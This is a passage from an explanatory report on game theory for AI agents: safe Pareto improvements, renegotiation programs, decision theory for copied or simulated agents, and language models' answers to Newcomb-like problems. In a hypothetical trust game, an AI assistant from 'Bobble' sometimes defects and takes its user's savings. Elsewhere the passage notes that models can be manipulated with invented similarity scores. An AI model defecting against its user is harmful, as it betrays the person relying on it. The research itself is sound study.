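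The simplest is a promise not to take certain actions, which they call disarmament. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She gains by adding loopholes, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which leaves them both with less flexibility. If Alice publicly gives up loopholes, Bob no longer needs a simple contract. In the numerical example, Alice and Bob each gain exactly 1, whatever demands they go on to make.

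In a token game, players make symbolic moves after committing to turn the result into real actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute over a seaway opened by melting ice. Each country can assert its claim with its navy or by announcement. If both use their navies, they go to war and each gets −10. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both make announcements, each gets 2. In the token game, the countries write "navy" or "announcement" on paper and reveal their choices together. They have promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each pair of choices, and these actions include claims on each other's waters that neither would make by default. The lotteries turn every payoff *v* into 0.6*v* + 2, so 5 stays 5, 2 becomes 3.2, 0 becomes 2 and −10 becomes −4.

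If both countries write "navy", they actually go to war half the time. The countries play the game themselves, with their real payoffs, so they can't pretend that a harmless clash is terrible. The clash must stay bad enough to preserve the structure of the game.

This limits what token games can do. The new payoffs must be a linear function of the old ones, and any outcome that can't be made better for one player without hurting another must keep its payoffs. If a two-player game can end in two such outcomes with different payoffs, the function must leave all payoffs unchanged. Ordinary Chicken therefore has no token-game SPI.

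### Payments, burned money and bets

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld extended their earlier work on token games by adding payments between players. Their first example is the usual game of Chicken, except that driver 2 can also concede, which gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and driver 2 a payoff of 0. Swerving is always better for driver 2 than conceding, so by default driver 2 doesn't concede. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, and driver 1 can share it by paying driver 2.

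The drivers write down "dare" or "swerve" and have promised to carry out the last column of this table:

| Written choices | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the drivers then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Driver 1 dares, driver 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Driver 2 concedes and receives 3 |
| Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Driver 2 concedes and receives 5 |
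| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Driver 2 concedes and receives 4 |

Every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5, so the two games are isomorphic. A driver confident of getting 5 still gets 5, but would have rejected an agreement to take 4 each. If the drivers play the mixed equilibrium, their average payoff rises from about 2.67 to 3.83 and the chance of a real crash falls from 1 in 36 to about 1 in 86.

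Players can also promise to destroy some of their own payoff, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call money burning. This can help by keeping one player's payoffs unchanged while the other's improve. In one of their games, the players replace an outcome worth 4 to player 1 and 0 to player 2 with actions worth 5 to each, and player 2 then burns all 5. Player 1 ends up with 5 instead of 4, and player 2 still gets 0. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if a two-player game has no ordinary token-game SPI, money burning can benefit at most one of the players.

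An outside bettor makes an SPI possible even in ordinary Chicken. The drivers promise to always take actions worth 6 in total, and to make payments that leave each with the payoff from the actions they wrote down. If both write "dare", they don't crash, but they pay the bettor 24 in total and end up with −9 each. A bettor who expects both to write "dare" 1 time in 36 would pay up to 24/36, or two thirds, for this contract. The drivers split the price, so each is better off in every case.

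The bettor is making an ordinary gamble and may lose. The scheme also requires that the sale doesn't affect how the drivers play, so the bettor must have no influence over them and the price must stay hidden until they have finished.

### How often an SPI exists

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested these methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, or 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff uniformly between 0 and 1. The last column below leaves out games in which only one player could gain.

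| Method | Games with an SPI | Games in which both can gain |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on a single outcome | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Agreement on a single outcome, with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| New payoffs for representatives | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| New payoffs, with duplicated actions | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| New payoffs, with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% |
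| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Token games with payments stand out, but 71 percent of their SPIs benefit only one player, so the other has little reason to take part in an elaborate agreement. When both players must gain, token games with payments do only slightly better than new payoffs combined with payments.

The shares depend on how much of a game the players can rule out as irrational. When Sauerberg and Oesterheld also removed actions that do worse than some random mixture of other actions, the share for token games with payments rose to 51.6 percent. The test used random tables of numbers, unlike real disputes, so it is better for comparing methods than for predicting how often countries or firms could use one.

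### Whether representatives play isomorphic games alike

The experiment counts SPIs that exist if the two assumptions hold. It doesn't test whether real players satisfy them, and the assumption about isomorphic games is open to doubt. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, pointed out that people often coordinate on whatever stands out, which can depend on the names of the actions. A representative who would back down from a threat of invasion might not back down from a diplomatic demand, even if the payoffs were the same.

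Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that matters belongs in the description of the game. The assumption then either doesn't apply or requires the players to carry the context over to the new game. This keeps the theorem valid but makes it harder to use, since someone has to judge which details matter.

In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) later allowed any assumptions about how outcomes in different games correspond. Someone who doubts that two games are alike can assume a weaker correspondence and check whether an improvement still follows. Deriving everything that follows from a set of assumptions is computationally hard in general, but for many natural assumptions, repeatedly applying a few simple rules finds every safe improvement.

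Players can avoid the isomorphism assumption if they can reveal what they would have done by default. They then promise to replace each bad default outcome with a better one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld give the example of a player who is known to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. Software may be a more common example, because others can run a program's default and see what it does.

### Whether players have a reason to join

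The original argument is for players who can't or won't estimate how the game will go. A player who has such estimates may worry that being open to compromise will weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) studied this problem at the Center on Long-Term Risk in London, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*.

In their example, two people use AI assistants to schedule a meeting. Slot 1 gives them payoffs of 3 and 1, slot 2 gives 1 and 3, and slot 3 gives 1 each. If the assistants don't agree, both people get 0. Each person expects the other's program to give in to a fixed demand, so each submits one that always insists on its owner's favourite slot. They submit the programs simultaneously. The programs can read each other's code but don't use it, and their demands clash, so there is no meeting.

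DiGiovanni and colleagues put such programs inside renegotiation programs. A renegotiation program checks whether its opponent also renegotiates and computes what their default programs would do. If the result is bad for both, it looks up a replacement. It plays the replacement if the opponent's program selected the same one, and otherwise follows its default. Here both programs could replace a clash with slot 3, giving each person 1 instead of 0.

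A player gets the default payoff if renegotiation fails and at least that much if it succeeds. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players never lose by adding renegotiation, as long as they are certain that opponents won't punish them for being willing to renegotiate. The researchers consider such punishment implausible because a program that fails to renegotiate behaves exactly like its default.

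But the proof assumes that each player's beliefs about the other's program stay fixed. If both people know that a clash will lead to slot 3, insisting on a favourite slot becomes less risky. Giving way and clashing then both yield 1, so neither person has a reason to give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer's representatives don't have this problem because they still treat a clash as a war.

Renegotiation also can't help against an opponent who has already committed to a program that doesn't allow it. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave open what happens when players commit one after another. In that case, a player's willingness to renegotiate might reveal private information to whoever commits next.

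### Which improvement to choose

Even players who all want an SPI may disagree about which one. Suppose the Demand Game had another unarmed demand, and that Aliceland would peacefully annex the desert if both sides made that demand. Aliceland would prefer an SPI that used this demand and Bobbesia would prefer the original SPI, so they would still have to bargain, now over which SPI to adopt.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a player can accept whichever SPI the other side proposes, as long as it can't be safely improved further. The player still does at least as well as by default. This works if only one side is stubborn, but two stubborn players need a fallback, which may be the original game.

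Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied random games where the players' favourite SPIs differ, and measured how much a player gains by accepting the other's favourite. With token games and payments, the player got on average only 9 percent of the gain from their own favourite. With new payoffs for representatives and duplicated actions, the figure was 75 percent. Payments create more opportunities to improve a game, but they also give the players more to disagree about.

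DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution in which each program lists several replacements it would accept, depending on the opponent's program. If the lists overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under assumptions similar to those for basic renegotiation, players have no reason to refuse terms that guarantee each of them their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no player can do better without another doing worse. In the scheduling example, the guaranteed payoff is 1 each. Tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each person 2 on average, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players may get no more than the guaranteed amount.

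## Decision theory for agents that can be predicted, copied or simulated

Safe Pareto improvements and program equilibria both rely on players who can commit in advance. Two copies of the same AI agent might cooperate without such a commitment, because each can expect the other to choose as it does. Philosophers disagree about whether that expectation is a good reason to cooperate.

### Playing against a copy

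Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma once against an exact copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, as before. They choose separately, and neither can influence the other.

Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice would cause. Cooperation is strictly dominated here, as in any Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agent defects. Its copy does the same, and each gets 1.

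Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats its own choice as evidence about everything else, including its copy's choice. It expects 3 if it cooperates, because it expects its copy to do the same, and 1 if it defects, so it cooperates. The copy doesn't have to be perfect. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *r*, cooperating yields 3*r* and defecting yields *r* + 5(1 − *r*) = 5 − 4*r*. Cooperating is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent.

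The best-known decision problem involving a predicted agent is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, an evidential reasoner expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both. A causal reasoner takes both, because the choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and taking both yields $1,000 more whatever it contains.

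About 39 percent of professional philosophers in a 2020 survey chose both boxes, the most common answer. The survey is cited in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) argues that taking both is correct in realistic versions of the problem.

Critics of evidential decision theory point to a case in which a lesion causes both lung cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Not smoking would be evidence of not having the lesion but wouldn't remove it, so giving up smoking for that reason seems irrational. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. Such an agent cooperates with its copy, which runs the same procedure, but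 still smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on the procedure's output.

Kundu and colleagues point out that many AI agents run on the same few models, because users want the most capable ones, and that different companies train their models on overlapping data. These similarities could affect whether a dispute turns into open conflict. In Chicken, two evidential reasoners who know they are exact copies swerve, because they get 3 each if both swerve and −9 each if both dare. Two causal reasoners could end up in the mixed equilibrium, where they crash 1 time in 36.

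### Selling boxes to a causal reasoner

Causal theorists accept that they leave Newcomb's problem with less money. They reply that the predictor had already decided how much was available, and that they took all of it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) therefore looked for a case in which a causal reasoner loses money it could have kept by walking away.

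A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Both know that her predictions are right 75 percent of the time.

A causal reasoner can't change what is in the boxes, so it estimates how likely each one is to contain money. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. Since *p*₀ + *p*₁ + *p*₂ = 1, the two boxes' probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. That box holds at least $1.50 on average by the buyer's estimate, so the buyer expects to gain at least $0.50 by buying it for $1.

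But whichever box the buyer takes contains money only if the seller predicted wrongly, which happens 25 percent of the time. On average, the box is worth $0.75 and the seller makes $0.25 per sale. An evidential reasoner takes this into account and buys nothing.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then change the example so that the buyer is certain to lose money, rather than losing it only on average. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A causal reasoner on Monday predicts its Tuesday choice as an outside observer would, so it expects to lose $0.25 on average if the sale goes ahead. It pays the $0.20, although it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

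The seller needs only a slight edge in predicting the buyer, so the scheme doesn't depend on a level of accuracy that a causal theorist may say nobody could reach. If she is right 55 percent of the time, she can use $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer still expects to gain at least $0.05, and the seller makes about $0.055 per sale. Most people are at least that predictable in rock-paper-scissors, and a seller who has the code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly.

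A buyer that tosses a coin the seller can't predict will pick the box with $3 half the time and gain $0.50 on average. But a causal reasoner has no reason to prefer the coin. It will toss one only if it thinks the boxes are equally good, and then choosing alphabetically would seem just as good to it. The seller can also empty both boxes whenever she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing would then cause a loss, so a causal reasoner would go back to choosing predictably.

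Other replies change the theory. An agent could follow the plan it would have committed to on Monday, which saves the $0.20 but doesn't prevent the loss when there is only one decision. It could also consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set that is worst for that option. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so the agent buys neither, but it still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This second reply looks like the causal theorist's best defence. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "devastating" for orthodox causal decision theory, but it is less damaging to the idea that one should take both boxes.

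Evidential reasoners can be inconsistent over time too. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, they would pay beforehand to commit to taking only one, but they take both once they have seen the contents.

### Cooperation between similar agents

The designer of an agent can avoid much of this dispute, because the agent's design causes other agents to respond differently. Even a causal reasoner should therefore consider those responses when choosing the design. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to study agents that can see only a number measuring how different they are from each other, and not each other's code.

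In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets *G* if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets *G* + 1, and the other gets 0. Each player submits an agent with a threshold. The agent sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. It cooperates if this total is no higher than its own threshold.

If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers its threshold by a small amount *x*. The gap also grows by *x*, so player 1's agent defects with probability 2*x*. Player 2's threshold is unchanged, so its agent defects with probability *x*. Player 1 gains 1 when its agent defects and loses *G* when the other agent does, so its average payoff is *G* + 2*x* − *Gx*. Lowering the threshold doesn't raise this payoff if *G* is at least 2, that is, if mutual cooperation is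 worth at least twice as much as mutual defection.

The result depends on how the noise is distributed. If the noise follows a bell curve and *G* is 2, the equilibrium thresholds can't be above the peak of the curve, so the agents cooperate at most half the time.

With a suitable measure of difference, any outcome that gives each player at least the minimax payoff can arise in equilibrium, just as when programs read each other's code. More natural measures allow fewer equilibria. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues prove this for symmetric games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each action. If the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for exact copies and gives little information when it is high, the best equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, because a player who was getting less could do better by submitting a copy of the other's agent.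 This partly solves the problem of equilibrium selection, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

The researchers tested whether agents can learn this by training pairs of neural networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating meant approximating a complicated function. Each player received −1 if both cooperated fully and −5 if both defected fully. Across 26 runs, networks that started from random settings and took turns adapting to each other generally ended in mutual defection. An agent has no reason to cooperate with similar agents until its opponent does too, and neither network was likely to arrive at that rule by chance.

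The researchers then pretrained each network to do well against its own copy and against random opponents. With this pretraining, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after pretraining but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Pretraining against random opponents may also prepare them poorly for a trained opponent that tries to exploit them.

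Kundu and colleagues tried a similar idea with language models. They told each of nine models how similar it was to the other player, from 0 to 100 percent, and asked for ten decisions at each score. Six models always defected at 0 percent, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent, and always cooperated at 100. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often reasoning that it couldn't control the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but never at 100. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

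The researchers explain the common pattern by treating similarity as the probability *b* that the other player would make the same change of strategy. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who abandons mutual cooperation gets *b* + 5(1 − *b*) = 5 − 4*b* on average, instead of 3, so cooperation is stable when *b* is at least 1/2. A causal reasoner who thinks the similarity is only a correlation would reject this calculation.

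The models relied far too much on the scores. The test that a score supposedly came from made little difference, even when it was a series of random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Someone could therefore exploit these models by inventing a high score.

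With real similarity scores, the results depended on how similarity was measured. When the researchers measured it by how often models agreed on moral or personality questions, the models achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, close to the result for mediators in CoopEval. When the researchers based the scores on answers to a very hard knowledge test, the models almost always defected. But when the models themselves judged similarity from each other's answers and reasoning on the same test, they gave high scores and mostly cooperated.

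### Paying to simulate another player

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can simulate the other and takes a deduction from its payoff for doing so.

In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Bobble takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects it to defect and walks away. Simulation would let her learn exactly what it will do, for $7,000.

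Bobble can't be honest every time, because Alice would then stop paying for simulations and Bobble would be tempted to cheat. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble defects. In thousands of dollars, Alice's expected payoff is 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d* if she trusts blindly and 25(1 − *d*) − 7 if she simulates. She is willing to mix the two when these are equal, so *d* is 7 percent. Bobble gets 25 by cooperating, or 150 by defecting if Alice trusts it blindly, so it will mix only if she trusts it blindly 1 time in 6. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

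If the price falls to $1,000, Alice still simulates 5 times in 6, but Bobble defects only 1 percent of the time. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away without simulating also remains.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation can help both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. Lack of trust counts as the only obstacle when both players would do better than in any equilibrium without simulation, if the simulated player could visibly commit to one action. The proof excludes some games with tied payoffs.

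In other games, simulation can hurt. It can't help the simulated player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It can even hurt the simulator. In Chicken, if one driver always simulates the other, the other can go straight, knowing that the simulator will foresee this and swerve. Simulation can also hurt both players when cooperation depends on privacy. For example, two people could start a profitable business together, but if one can simulate the other's choice of password and steal the proceeds, the other will refuse to join and neither will make a profit.

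In these examples, simulation reveals the exact action, even if the agent chooses at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) studies simulation that reveals only the probabilities. In its version of the trust game, Alice gains $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects. Once she has paid to simulate, she will trust any robot that cooperates at least five times in six, because she at least breaks even on average. Bob therefore has no reason to submit a robot that cooperates more often than that. Alice then can't recover the cost of simulating, so she doesn't simulate, and without simulation she walks away. Simulation of this kind never helps when the simulated player can respond to what the simulator does.

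Giving Alice a less risky option can help. Suppose she can trust Bob partially, gaining $10,000 if the robot cooperates and losing $25,000 if it defects, and the robot can't tell how far she trusts it. She prefers full trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88 percent. Bob earns more from full trust, so he has a reason to keep the robot cooperating that often. Alice then gains about $5,900 on average before paying for the simulation, and if simulation is cheap enough, there is an equilibrium in which both profit. Unpredictability can also protect privacy, since learning that someone chose a password at random doesn't reveal the password.

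### Simulations within simulations

Letting both agents watch a simulation of their game before they play doesn't by itself lead to cooperation. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, agents who have just seen one know they are in the real game. Their choices can no longer influence anyone, so they defect.

Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, therefore let the simulated agents watch a simulation too, and so on. At each level, a further simulation runs with probability *p*, say 99 percent, so the chain eventually ends. Only the real agents' choices count, but no agent can tell whether it is real.

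Suppose all agents cooperate unless they have seen a defection, and one of them considers defecting. From its point of view, it is real with probability 1 − *p*, and defecting gains it 2 (5 instead of 3). With probability *p* it is in a simulation, and its defection leads the real agents to defect and lose 2 each (1 instead of 3). Cooperating is at least as good when 2*p* ≥ 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least 1/2.

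This is the same condition as for patient players in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that the two settings are equivalent for any game. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore also applies to games with simulation, including its bad and unequal equilibria.

An agent cooperates here because others may be watching it in a simulation. This is an ordinary causal reason, so cooperation doesn't depend on the answer to Newcomb's problem. It also matters little which theory the agent uses to estimate whether it is real, because by the time it acts, it knows how many simulations ran below it, and most of the rival theories then give the same probability.

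The scheme fails if agents can tell a simulation from the real world. A capable agent might find an experiment that exposes the simulation, and convincing simulations become harder to build as situations grow more complicated. Simulation in general also carries the risk that the other side shares one program and then deploys another.

### What language models say about Newcomb-like problems

In December 2024, Oesterheld and co-authors published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. According to *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, the main finding was that models that reasoned better about decision theory were more likely to take one box, as were models that scored higher on general measures of ability.

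The dataset, now called DTBench, contains 537 multiple-choice questions, according to the research group Epoch AI. Of these, 407 have correct answers, such as questions about what a causal reasoner would do in a given case, and 130 ask what the model itself favours. Guessing gets 40 percent of the first group right. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 got 98 percent right, which leaves little room to measure further progress.

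Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.7 again linked greater ability to answers that favor evidential decision theory, according to Kundu and colleagues. Models' preferences are still worth tracking, but this correlation can't settle which theory is right, because training can change those preferences. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, a LessWrong post, describes how Kimi K2.6 was trained on a Prisoner's Dilemma against copies of itself. The training method compared each attempt with other attempts by the same model. Against any given set of opponents, defecting earned one point more than cooperating, so training rewarded defection even though the copies would all have done better if they had all cooperated.

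Afterwards, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory when asked directly. On DTBench's 130 preference questions, 24 answers moved from evidential to causal and 2 moved the other way. The training was deliberately artificial, and ordinary multi-agent training could have a much smaller effect. In the same study, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in all 100 answers.
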